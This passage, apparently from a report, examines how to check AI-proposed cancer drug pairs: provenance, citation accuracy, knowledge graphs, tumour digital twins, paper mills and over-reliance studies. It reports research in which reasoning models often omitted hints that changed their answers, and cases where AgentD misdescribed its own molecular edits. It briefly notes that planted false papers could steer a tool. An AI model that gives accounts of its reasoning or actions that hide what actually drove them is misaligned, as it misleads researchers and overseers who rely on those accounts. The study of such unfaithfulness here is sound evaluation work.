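Kosmos, an AI agent from the company Edison Scientific, comes close to this standard for sources. A user gives it a dataset and a research objective, and it analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) write in *Kosmos* that every statement in the agent's reports cites either a paper or the notebook of code that produced the result. CoDHy marks whether a pair comes from recorded links or inferred similarity, but labelling each step would be more useful than labelling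 the whole pair.

An average Kosmos run reads 1,500 papers. At the 15 minutes per paper that Mitchener and colleagues assume for an expert, rereading them would take 375 hours, so nobody can check everything behind such a report. Good provenance lets a researcher pick out the few statements the lead depends on.

### A checking procedure

The order of these steps matters, because the later searches need the results of the earlier ones.

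1. Resolve the drug names. Look up both drugs in a chemical database such as ChEMBL, and write down each one's identifier, brand names and development codes. This exposes a "pair" like osimertinib and AZD9291, which is one drug. AgentD, an LLM agent that Ock, Meda and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery*, built for early drug discovery, fetches the structures of known drugs from ChEMBL, which is safer than letting an LLM write them from memory.
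2. Open each source. Confirm that the paper exists, find the passage, and compare it with the tool's sentence. The paper may cover only one of the two drugs, or it may report that a protein is more common in tumours when the tool claims that blocking the protein kills them. If the source is a review, go to the original experiment.
3. Match the cancer type and the dose. Headlines and abstracts aren't enough for this. Healthcare Today's *UCL researchers develop tool for aggressive blood cancers* (2026) is about breast cancer, as its first paragraphs make clear, and software that read only the title would file it under the wrong disease. For the dose, compare the concentration in the experiment with the concentration that the drug reaches in patients' blood. An effect at 10 micromolar means little if patients never get above 0.5.
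4. Look for retractions and failed trials. PubMed marks retracted papers, and the Retraction Watch database covers many more journals. Search trial registries for both drugs under all their names, including trials that stopped early or never published results. Read the reason for stopping, since toxicity counts against the pair and a sponsor running out of money doesn't.
5. Search for the pair again independently. Ideally, the person who does this hasn't read the tool's rationale, because someone who knows the proposed mechanism will tend to search for that mechanism. The search should include words such as "antagonism" and "no benefit", and the full results of large screens as well as papers.

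The team can drop the lead if it finds that the two drugs are actually the same drug, or that the combination was too toxic in a trial. If a citation is wrong, the statement it was meant to support may still be true, so the team should mark the statement as unsupported and look for another source.

### How often the statements and citations are right

An evaluation has to measure accuracy and citation support separately, because a tool can make a true statement but cite a paper that doesn't support it, or accurately repeat a false claim from the paper it cites.

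Mitchener and colleagues measured accuracy. They took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked expert scientists to classify each as supported or refuted, using their own analysis or literature search. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so the results don't show how often its citations were right. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% confidence interval |
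|---|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| From the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The synthesis statements matter most for a drug combination. The claim that drug A blocks protein X comes from the literature, but the conclusion that drug A should therefore be combined with drug B is an interpretation. Nineteen statements are too few for a precise estimate, and none of the seven discoveries in the paper is a cancer drug pair. Still, it makes sense that an agent would report facts more reliably than it draws conclusions from them.

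Errors also add up over a chain of statements. Suppose a lead depends on three facts from the literature, one data analysis and one synthesis. If errors are independent, the chance that all five are accurate is

$$0.821^3 \times 0.855 \times 0.579 \approx 0.27$$

Errors probably cluster in practice, which would raise this figure, but a report that is 79% accurate can still contain many leads with at least one false step.

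In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the sources LLMs cite support their answers to medical questions. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported by the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The questions were common ones, and their answers should be easier to source than claims about an obscure drug pair.

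Both evaluations used models that are now outdated, and current ones very likely do better. In about a day, a buyer can estimate how often a specific tool's citations support its claims by picking 50 sentence-citation pairs at random and reading the cited passages. If 45 of the citations support their sentences, the 95% confidence interval is 79% to 96%. The buyer should repeat the check after a major model update.

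### Paths through a knowledge graph

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the tool arrived at its output. An unfaithful explanation can contain only true statements, so checking its sources won't show that it is unfaithful.

Tools built on knowledge graphs often explain a lead by showing a path of links, such as "drug A blocks EGFR, EGFR is overactive in some breast cancers, and drug B treats breast cancer." Each link is a separate claim that a researcher can look up, which is the main advantage of this format. But the same kind of path connects drug A to every other drug that treats breast cancer, so it gives no reason to prefer drug B.

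How the tool calculates its scores determines whether the path shows why it chose the pair. If it scores pairs by counting or weighing paths, the displayed path is part of the reason. If it uses embeddings, as DualKG-DC does, the score combines information from everything near the two drugs, and the path is at best a small part of that information. A developer can test this by deleting the links in the path, recomputing the embeddings and scoring the pair again. If the score barely changes, the tool would have suggested the pair without those facts.

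The links themselves may be wrong, since a tool that automatically imports pathway databases also imports their errors. Clarke, Barker and colleagues (2026) decided that existing databases were not accurate enough for the model of lung cancer signalling in *Virtual Tumors Enable Prediction of Personalized Therapeutic Combinations*, so they collected the interactions by hand from 171 papers.

### A model's written reasoning

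An LLM can write a fluent explanation of a lead, including a mechanism. A researcher can check the supporting claims in the usual way. But the explanation doesn't reliably show why the model produced the lead, because the model generates both the lead and the explanation as text.

AgentD uses an LLM to improve molecules by changing their structure, and the LLM describes each change. These descriptions can be compared with the actual changes, and they do not always match. In one case, the described change was to replace a nitro group with hydrogen. The LLM did this but also removed a carbonyl group that it had not mentioned. The molecule's predicted permeability improved, so a user who looked only at the description and the result would have credited the wrong change. In another case, the described change was to replace a methoxy group with an ethoxy group, but the molecule lost an oxygen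 atom instead.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The study added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to the hinted one. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may disclose more, but the result suggests that an LLM that proposes a drug pair because of a press release in its training data might justify the pair with a mechanism and never mention the press release.

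A team can try a similar experiment on its own tool by removing the paper that the tool cites as decisive, or replacing it with one that reports the opposite result, and running the tool again. If the same drug pair comes back with a different justification, that paper wasn't the reason the tool suggested it.

### Executable models and the tumour "digital twin"

An executable mechanistic model is a set of explicit rules that a computer can run to simulate how parts of a cell affect one another. The lung cancer model by Clarke and colleagues has 160 nodes, representing genes, proteins or processes such as cell death, and 360 links between them. Each node has a level from 0 (very low activity) to 3 (very high). By default, a node's target level is the average level of its activators minus the average level of its inhibitors. A growth signal with activators at 3 and 1 and an inhibitor at 1 therefore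 has a target of 2 − 1 = 1. If a drug sets the stronger activator to 0, the activator average falls to 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the signal switches off.

To represent a particular tumour, the researchers fix mutated genes at 0 or 3. They then switch off the targets of one or two drugs and update every node, by at most one level per step, until the network settles or repeats a cycle. The predicted effect on growth is the level of cell proliferation minus the level of cell death. Anyone can trace the calculation from that number back to the drug, so the explanation necessarily matches how the model made the prediction.

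An explanation can match the model and still be wrong about the tumour. Clarke and colleagues adjusted their model's rules until it agreed with published experiments, and where the literature didn't give the strength of an interaction, they chose the value that fitted best. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect in 91% of those experiments, but because it was fitted to them, this figure doesn't show how accurate it would be on new ones.

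The test on new data was a screen that switched off genes in six irradiated cell lines. It found 12 genes in the model whose loss made cells more sensitive to radiation, and the model had predicted nine of them. The researchers didn't count false positives, because large screens miss many real effects, so the result is similar to a sensitivity of 75% with unknown specificity. They also changed how the model treats mutations in one gene, ATM, after seeing the first screen's results. In a smaller follow-up, blocking ATM also made healthy cells more sensitive, which the model had not predicted. The model has only four levels of activity and no continuous doses, so it can't estimate synergy and instead predicts something closer to HSA excess.

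Jasmin Fisher of University College London, who worked on the lung model, also led the breast cancer study with colleagues in Cambridge. *Tumor digital twins uncover therapeutic strategies in triple-negative breast cancer*, published in October 2026, uses symbolic AI (explicit logical rules) to model an individual patient's tumour from its genetic data. The team built these "digital twins" for 31 patients from PARTNER, a trial of chemotherapy with or without the drug olaparib, and simulated both treatments and no treatment on each twin. Healthcare Today reports that in 74% of cases the twins correctly predicted whether treatment would work.

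If that means 23 of the 31 patients, the 95% confidence interval is 57% to 86%. Thirteen patients did not respond fully, so always predicting a full response would have been right for the other 18, or 58%. *The PARTNER trial of neoadjuvant olaparib with chemotherapy in triple-negative breast cancer* reports that about half of the 559 patients in the whole trial had no detectable invasive cancer left at surgery. The twins probably do better than always predicting a full response, but 31 patients are barely enough to tell.

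The twins also suggested at least one extra targeted treatment for 12 of the 13 patients without a full response, and predicted that it could clear the invasive cancer in ten of them. As Хусаинов notes in *Цифровой двойник опухоли предсказал ответ на лечение*, a Russian medical news article, the patients never received these treatments, so the figures count only computer proposals. High numbers like these are also easy to reach when a program can try many options. The lung model, for instance, has 95 druggable nodes, which make 4,465 possible pairs per tumour, and it would be surprising if none worked in the simulation.

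Even so, an executable model gives a laboratory more to test than the other kinds of explanation. If the model predicts that a drug pair works by switching off a growth signal, researchers can measure that signal in treated cells. If the signal stays on, they know which part of the reasoning failed, even if the cells die. Fisher presents the twins as an aid to clinicians, who may reject a suggested drug if, for example, it is too toxic.

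### Retracted, fabricated and missing papers

A tool can cite and describe a paper accurately and still mislead the user because the paper is unreliable. In one test, Ock and colleagues asked AgentD why the leukaemia drug venetoclax works well with drugs called proteasome inhibitors. With access to the literature, AgentD gave a detailed answer that closely followed the paper they had based the question on, while GPT-4o alone gave a more generic answer. Retrieval makes an answer follow its sources more closely, which is useful if the paper is sound but dangerous if it is fabricated.

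Claims from retracted papers can remain in several places. An LLM may have learned a result before the journal retracted the paper, and its training text may not include the retraction notice. A knowledge graph may still contain a link that software extracted from the paper years ago. Copies of the PDF on other websites often carry no warning, and later reviews may repeat the claim. Developers can remove much of this material by storing the source paper's identifier with every link and regularly checking the identifiers against a retraction database. If they store only "drug A inhibits protein X", they can't tell which links came from retracted papers.

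Most fabricated papers never reach a retraction database. Many come from paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts to researchers. Cancer biology suits them because they can produce thousands of plausible papers by changing the names in a template such as "gene X drives growth in cancer Y through pathway Z". In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise the titles and abstracts of known paper-mill articles. It flagged about 10% of the 2.6 million cancer papers they screened. The share of fabricated papers could be lower, because a flagged paper only resembles paper-mill work. It could also be higher if the mills have changed their templates and the model missed the newer papers.

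If roughly 10% of papers are fabricated, and each link in a four-link path comes from one randomly chosen paper, about 34% of paths contain at least one fabricated link (1 − 0.9⁴). Careful curation should reduce this share a lot. Counting papers may not help much, because paper mills can produce several articles on the same gene, and a tool that rewards support from multiple sources will treat these as independent confirmation. A researcher who finds three papers for a crucial claim should check whether they come from different laboratories and whether they share any images or unusual phrases. Someone could also plant false papers or database entries to influence a tool's suggestions, and tracing claims to independent sources partly protects against this too.

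Unpublished negative results are harder to detect than a bad paper because a literature search can't find them. Suppose 20 laboratories test a drug pair that does nothing, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one of them will see an effect. If it publishes and the other 19 don't, an LLM that searches the literature will find one positive study and no contrary evidence. Complete screens such as ALMANAC help because they also include the pairs that failed. If a pair shows no effect in a complete screen but a strong effect in a single paper, the team should check for differences in cell line and dose before believing the paper.

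### Whether a correct prediction needs an explanation

Some developers would object that this effort is misplaced, because what matters is whether the pair works. Doctors have often used drugs before anyone understood how they worked. The FDA approved thalidomide for multiple myeloma in 2006, but researchers identified the main protein it acts on only in 2010. A model that has proved accurate on new drug pairs deserves some trust even without an explanation for its predictions, and requiring a persuasive one could favour tools that write well even if their predictions are less accurate.

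A researcher can check a lead without knowing how the model works. CLC-Pred Synergy, for example, gives a probability and no mechanism, but a researcher can still confirm which compounds the two drug names refer to, look for failed trials and search for earlier tests of the pair. These checks matter because nobody knows before the experiment which predictions are correct. For choosing pairs to fill spare wells, a measured hit rate is more useful than any rationale, which is a good reason not to require every model to be interpretable.

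When a rationale turns out to be false, the value of the lead depends on whether an LLM proposed the drug pair or only explained it. If an LLM proposed the pair and the rationale was the only evidence for it, the lead is no better than an arbitrary pair of similar drugs. If a model trained on screening data ranked the pair and an LLM added the rationale afterwards, the model's measured hit rate still applies, so the team should discard the rationale but may keep the lead. To make this decision, the team needs a provenance record of which component proposed the pair and which wrote the rationale.

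Reported accuracy needs checking too. In 2006, a group at Duke University published gene signatures, derived from cell lines, that appeared to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, biostatisticians at another cancer centre, tried to reproduce the results from the public data. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009), they reported that some gene lists were off by one row and some "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed, so doctors using a signature could have chosen the drug least likely to help. By then, Duke had begun trials that used the signatures to choose patients' treatment. The journal retracted the 2006 paper in 2011. Baggerly and Coombes found the errors by tracing the published numbers back to the data, without a biological explanation of the signatures.

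## Recognising and measuring over-reliance on machine-generated leads

Tracing a lead back to its sources protects a laboratory only if someone acts on the findings. Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when the available evidence should have led the user to reject or check it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. People also under-rely on tools by rejecting good advice.

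### Measuring both kinds of error

Accepting a lead that later fails is a mistake only if the reviewer could have found a problem beforehand, such as a single drug listed under two names or a cited paper that reports the opposite result. A failed experiment alone doesn't prove that anyone relied too much on the tool, because when synergy is rare, even a careful reviewer will accept many leads that fail.

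To measure over-reliance, a team therefore needs leads with known faults. Suppose it collects 100 leads, confirms that the evidence behind 60 of them is sound, and plants a fault in each of the other 40. A pharmacologist who doesn't know which are which then reviews them all:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sound lead (60) | 51: correct | 9: under-reliance |
| Faulty lead (40) | 22: over-reliance | 18: correct |

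The over-reliance rate is 22 / 40 = 55%, and the under-reliance rate is 9 / 60 = 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the over-reliance rate is wide, from 40% to 69%, because there were only 40 faulty leads.

A reviewer can eliminate under-reliance by accepting every lead, or over-reliance by rejecting every lead, but only by raising the other rate. A more useful measure is the difference between the share of sound leads that the pharmacologist accepted (85%) and the share of faulty leads accepted (55%), which is 30 percentage points. This difference would be about zero for anyone who decided without reading the leads.

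Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. The pharmacologist was right about 69 of the 100 leads, compared with 60 for someone who accepted them all. If only 5 of the leads had been faulty, the pharmacologist would have got about 83 right with the same two rates, and someone who accepted them all would have got 95 right. A test on the tool's ordinary output could therefore give higher scores to people who don't check.

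The table also doesn't show whether the tool caused the errors, since the pharmacologist might have accepted the same faulty pairs without it. To find out, the team can ask for a judgement before and after showing the tool's output. *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) used this design with 50 US physicians. They watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about risk and treatment, and reconsidered their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. In the example, the pharmacologist might first see only the drug names and sources, and reject 30 of the 40 faulty leads. If the pharmacologist then accepts 12 of those 30 after seeing the tool's rank and rationale, the tool has overturned 40% of the correct judgements.

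Writing down an answer first may make people less willing to change it, so this design could underestimate reliance in ordinary use. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes such an experiment, with 101 radiologists and 2,020 assessments. Some radiologists saw only an LLM's diagnosis, others its five most likely diagnoses in order, and others a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The developer of a combination tool could compare a bare drug pair, a ranked list of five pairs and a pair with a written rationale, and calculate the over-reliance rate for each.

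### Why people accept bad leads

A tool's written rationale nearly always supports the lead. Bao and colleagues, who collected scientists' ratings of AI-written hypotheses, also counted how often LLMs proposed that an expected effect was absent. The scientists had done this in 0.8% of their papers, and all 26 LLMs did it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed no effect, none of the models did. The second drug in a pair often adds nothing, but a researcher is unlikely to learn this from an LLM's rationale.

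A score with decimals probably makes this worse, because 4.91 looks like a measurement even when an LLM chose part of it.

People also tend to stay close to the first option or number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who starts from a tool's list will probably ask whether the first pair is acceptable, and may never ask which pair they would have chosen. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Anchoring on the AI's list is a greater risk when the AI proposes the ideas.

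The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. They could have opened a paper or run the code outside the chat, so they didn't necessarily accept the other two-thirds unchecked.

Checking takes time that researchers may not have. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three-quarters, about enough to check the sources behind one lead. For a researcher who receives ten leads a week, checking them all would take longer than the time AI saves.

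Many researchers also have little training in how to check. Aiken (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training.

Slow feedback makes it hard to learn from mistakes. A bad lead can take weeks to fail in cells and months to fail in mice, and a single failure is weak evidence about the tool. Suppose a developer advertises a hit rate of 24%, but the true rate in a buyer's laboratory is 10%. If the laboratory tests ten leads, it will get at most one hit about 74% of the time. But it would also get at most one hit 27% of the time if the advertised rate were true, so the buyer could easily go a year without noticing that the rate was lower than advertised.

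Frequent failures can also lead people to rely on a tool too little. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer computer alerts when they receive them repeatedly. A team that has seen nine leads fail in a row may stop reading the tool's output, even if a hit rate of one in ten is twice what it would get by picking pairs at random.

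### Experiments with clinicians

Clinicians are useful subjects for measuring reliance because researchers can choose cases with a known diagnosis and control when the AI is wrong. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, summarised by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. According to the original paper, published in JAMA in 2023, the clinicians assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and were 73% accurate without AI. Advice from an unbiased model raised accuracy by only 2.9 points, about a quarter of the size of the drop caused by biased advice.

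The researchers also tested whether explanations would help. Some clinicians saw images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the AI's answer, which could in principle reveal that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. Even with these explanations, the biased AI reduced accuracy by 9.1 points. This was about two points better than without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

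Other studies of explanations measured average accuracy, and the results are mixed:

| Participants | AI alone | AI with explanations | Was the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% | No |
| 116 clinicians diagnosing melanoma | about 72% | Little change | No |
| 76 dermatologists diagnosing melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% | Yes |

The first row comes from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that also gives the neurosurgeons' accuracy without AI as 82.5%. So the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, but showing which parts of the scan had influenced that prediction added almost nothing. The second row is from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. As its title suggests, explanations can increase clinicians' trust in a system; if they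 do so without making clinicians more accurate, that is not obviously an improvement.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the source of the third row, gives the best evidence in favour of explanations. But the benefit was small and uneven, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. An average over all cases also can't show whether explanations helped people reject wrong advice or only made them more willing to accept right advice. The JAMA study is more relevant to over-reliance because it directly measured whether explanations helped people reject wrong advice.

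These explanations were all for images. With an LLM's written rationale, the reader can check each claim, but the text can also persuade in a way that a highlighted X-ray can't.

LLMs have been studied less in real clinics. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review of 4,609 clinical LLM studies, of which only 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. They also describe the use of LLM advice in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Of these, 67 (58%) appeared in the final notes, which is close to the over-reliance rate in the invented example above. Some clinicians may have planned the same treatment before they saw the advice, so the LLM may have caused a smaller share.

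A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. It also reported no serious adverse events attributed to the LLM. One possible reason is that the LLM also prevented harm. In the earlier study, clinicians fully removed an existing risk in 118 encounters, almost exactly the number that involved harmful advice.

Professional experience may not be enough to protect people from bad AI advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment in which radiographers and students received correct and incorrect AI feedback on images. The radiographers were more accurate than the students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Participants used their own devices and viewed images one at a time, so both groups probably did worse than they would at work.

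It is uncertain whether cancer researchers would behave like these clinicians. A radiologist has seen many similar scans and learned how the cases turned out, whereas nobody has experience with a drug pair that no laboratory has tested. That should make bad advice harder to recognise. But a research team has days to decide, can discuss the lead with colleagues and can test it cheaply in cells first. It is reasonable to expect researchers to follow some bad advice that they would have rejected on their own, but not to expect the same 11-point loss or 58% over-reliance rate. Bao and colleagues asked thousands of biologists and some chemists how willing they were to pursue each hypothesis, but nobody tested the hypotheses, so the answers can't show who relied too much on AI. A laboratory that wants its own figure can plant faults in a set of leads and count how many of the faulty leads its researchers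 accept.

### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

A reviewer who finds no fault in a lead still has to decide whether it is promising. It is unclear how well anyone can do this, because researchers rarely carry out both the ideas they like and the ones they don't. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports an experiment that compared ratings of ideas before and after they were carried out.

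They recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and randomly gave each one an idea from a human expert or from an LLM. The researchers did not know which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours on their project and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Si and colleagues already had scores for the same ideas from before the work began. On a scale of 1 to 10, the averages were:

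| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored better than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and worse on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more, but it is less certain that they ended up worse. The final difference is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but not if each project counts once. Counting each project once is safer because four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent.

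More importantly for anyone choosing leads, the scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Reviewers had often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that a proposal would be worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements, but the same could be said of almost any drug pair. After the experiments, reviewers commented much more on the results, missing comparisons and cost.

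Six of the AI ideas had an attractive feature, human evaluation of the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Removing those six ideas didn't change the conclusions. A drug pair could lose an attractive feature in a similar way if the rationale calls for fresh tumour tissue and the laboratory can only afford a cell line.

The experiment tested only ideas about ways of prompting LLMs, and the AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Newer models may propose better ideas, and the drop in scores may be smaller in biology. But human reviewers also have difficulty predicting which ideas will work, and a better idea generator wouldn't change that.

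LLMs don't yet seem to be a good substitute for those reviewers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

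The results also depend on whether the two proposals answer the same research question. In 74 of the pairs they answered different questions, and Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of these, or about 51. It got about 55 right in total, so it must have got only about 4 of the other 18, where guessing would give 9. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. A laboratory that asks an LLM to choose between four leads for the same cancer is also comparing answers to one question, so it may have the same problem, although 18 pairs are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

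The human figure of 77% is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark covers the easier cases. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on their preferences only 53% of the time. Discussion and keeping only high-confidence judgements raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised it further. The benchmark also measures agreement with other researchers, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see who was right. A reader of *TASTE* commented on the forum LessWrong that people seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model couldn't search the web, so both might do better with more resources.

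Bao and colleagues found something similar with scientists in other fields. When LLM judges compared two hypotheses, they agreed with the scientists about novelty 53% to 61% of the time, and their choices changed when the researchers put the question in a logically equivalent form. A smaller model that the researchers trained on scientists' preferences did better than the other judges, and predicted a scientist's ratings better than another reviewer could. This model might be useful for sorting a long list, but it learned which ideas scientists like, and Si and colleagues' results suggest that these can be quite different from the ideas that work.

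### Queues, narrower choices and lost skills

Generating leads is now much faster than testing them. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. These figures may overstate the change, because the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. Most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI tools.

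A longer queue can help a laboratory if the new leads are better than the old ones, because it then has more good experiments to choose from. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) asked Codreanu about the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Codreanu said the study hadn't examined it, but many of them seemed worth considering.

A team can over-rely on an AI tool because it produces too many leads to check, even if everyone on the team is sceptical of AI. Suppose a tool produces 60 leads a month and the laboratory can test 20. After a year, 480 leads are waiting, which is two years of work. Somebody has to choose which leads to test, but checking the sources of all 60 new ones at an hour and a half each would take 90 hours a month, more than half of a full-time job. A team without that time will probably test whatever the tool ranks first.

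*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing candidates by plausibility, cost and how much testing them would reduce uncertainty. A pair with a 90% chance of synergy can be a worse choice than one with a 50% chance on the last criterion, because its result is easier to predict. Few tools rank leads this way, so a laboratory that follows a tool's ranking may spend money on tests that only confirm what it already expected.

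AI may also narrow the range of questions that scientists study. According to Gamble, about half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported greater ambition and broader research agendas. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that AI tools benefit individual scientists while narrowing the focus of science as a whole. Bao and colleagues found that the spread of topics across 39 million papers shrank after the release of ChatGPT, but many other things also changed, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI was responsible.

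The effect may depend on the model. Bao and colleagues found that older LLMs, which answer without reasoning first, tended to propose similar hypotheses, while those from reasoning models were as varied as the scientists' own. But even a model with varied ideas can narrow the range of ideas a field tests if everyone uses it in the same way. If ten laboratories ask the same tool about pancreatic cancer and each tests the top 20 pairs, they run 200 tests and may learn about only 20 pairs. They would find out which results repeat, which is valuable for a few promising pairs but a poor use of most of the tests.

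Loss of skill is harder to assess. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list it among the long-term effects of AI in healthcare that researchers have barely quantified. It is plausible in drug discovery, because a junior scientist who has only edited a tool's list gets little practice at proposing drug pairs or noticing that one is missing. A laboratory could check for this by asking staff once a year to rank pairs from an old, unpublished screen without AI, and comparing their rankings with the measurements. People get slow feedback on drug pairs even without AI, so they may never have been very good at judging them and may have little skill to lose.

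### The case for trusting the tool more

Scientists have their own biases when choosing hypotheses, so their choices aren't a neutral standard for judging over-reliance. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. A hypothesis's probability of being true affected their willingness more than twice as much as its novelty or feasibility did, and this preference for safe ideas was strongest in biology and medicine. More highly cited scientists were also less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, even after accounting for their ratings of those hypotheses.

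That could be under-reliance, although the senior scientists may have seen problems that the ratings didn't capture. They also have less reason to take up other people's ideas when they have plenty of their own. But a laboratory head who rejects pairs because the drugs are unfamiliar makes the same kind of mistake as one who accepts them because the rationale is fluent.

How much each error matters depends on the experiment the laboratory is choosing leads for. The tool in the earlier example has a positive predictive value of 24% when 5% of all pairs are synergistic, so twenty of its leads would contain about five synergistic pairs, compared with one among twenty random pairs. Testing a lead is worthwhile if missing a hit would be more than 3.2 times as bad as a failed test (0.76 / 0.24). This is almost certainly true when filling spare wells on a plate, so the team should accept leads freely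 and worry more about rejecting good ones. In a mouse study, where a failed test is much worse, it makes sense to reject any lead with an unresolved doubt.

Random choice is also too easy a standard, because an experienced pharmacologist may do much better than 5%. If the pharmacologist's pairs succeed 12% of the time and the tool's succeed 24% of the time, a laboratory would have to test about 160 pairs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few laboratories will do that for one tool, but several could pool their results if they recorded who or what proposed each pair.

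## Testing leads in the laboratory

An experiment can show whether a drug pair works in a particular kind of cell. It is much harder to show that a good result reflects the tool's ability to choose effective pairs, especially when the laboratory tests only a dozen pairs. Researchers have published laboratory tests of leads from GPT-4 in breast cancer, from Google's Co-Scientist in leukaemia, and from C2S-Scale, an LLM trained on data from single cells.

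### GPT-4's twelve pairs for breast cancer

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues report asking GPT-4 for new drug pairs that would harm MCF7 cells, a widely used breast cancer line, but spare MCF10A cells, a non-cancerous breast line. They also asked for pairs that might be synergistic and for drugs that were affordable and preferably FDA-approved. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs made up entirely of non-cancer drugs, such as disulfiram (for alcoholism) with simvastatin (for high cholesterol). The researchers found none of these pairs in the cancer literature.

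GPT-4 also chose two positive controls, which were pairs of breast cancer drugs that should work, and two negative controls, which were pairs that should do nothing. An automated laboratory treated both cell lines with doses of up to 25 micromolar. The program SynergyFinder then gave each pair an HSA score, which is roughly how many percentage points the pair outperformed the better of its two drugs by, averaged over the doses.

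| Pair | Role | HSA score in MCF7 |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole + atenolol | Lead | 4.83 |
| Simvastatin + disulfiram | Lead | 3.29 |
| Dipyridamole + mebendazole | Lead | 2.49 |
| Doxorubicin + cyclophosphamide | Positive control | 1.02 |
| Furosemide + mebendazole | Lead | 0.72 |
| Disulfiram + hydroxychloroquine | Lead | 0.60 |
| Acarbose + itraconazole | Lead | −1.36 |
| Disulfiram + sildenafil | Lead | −1.63 |
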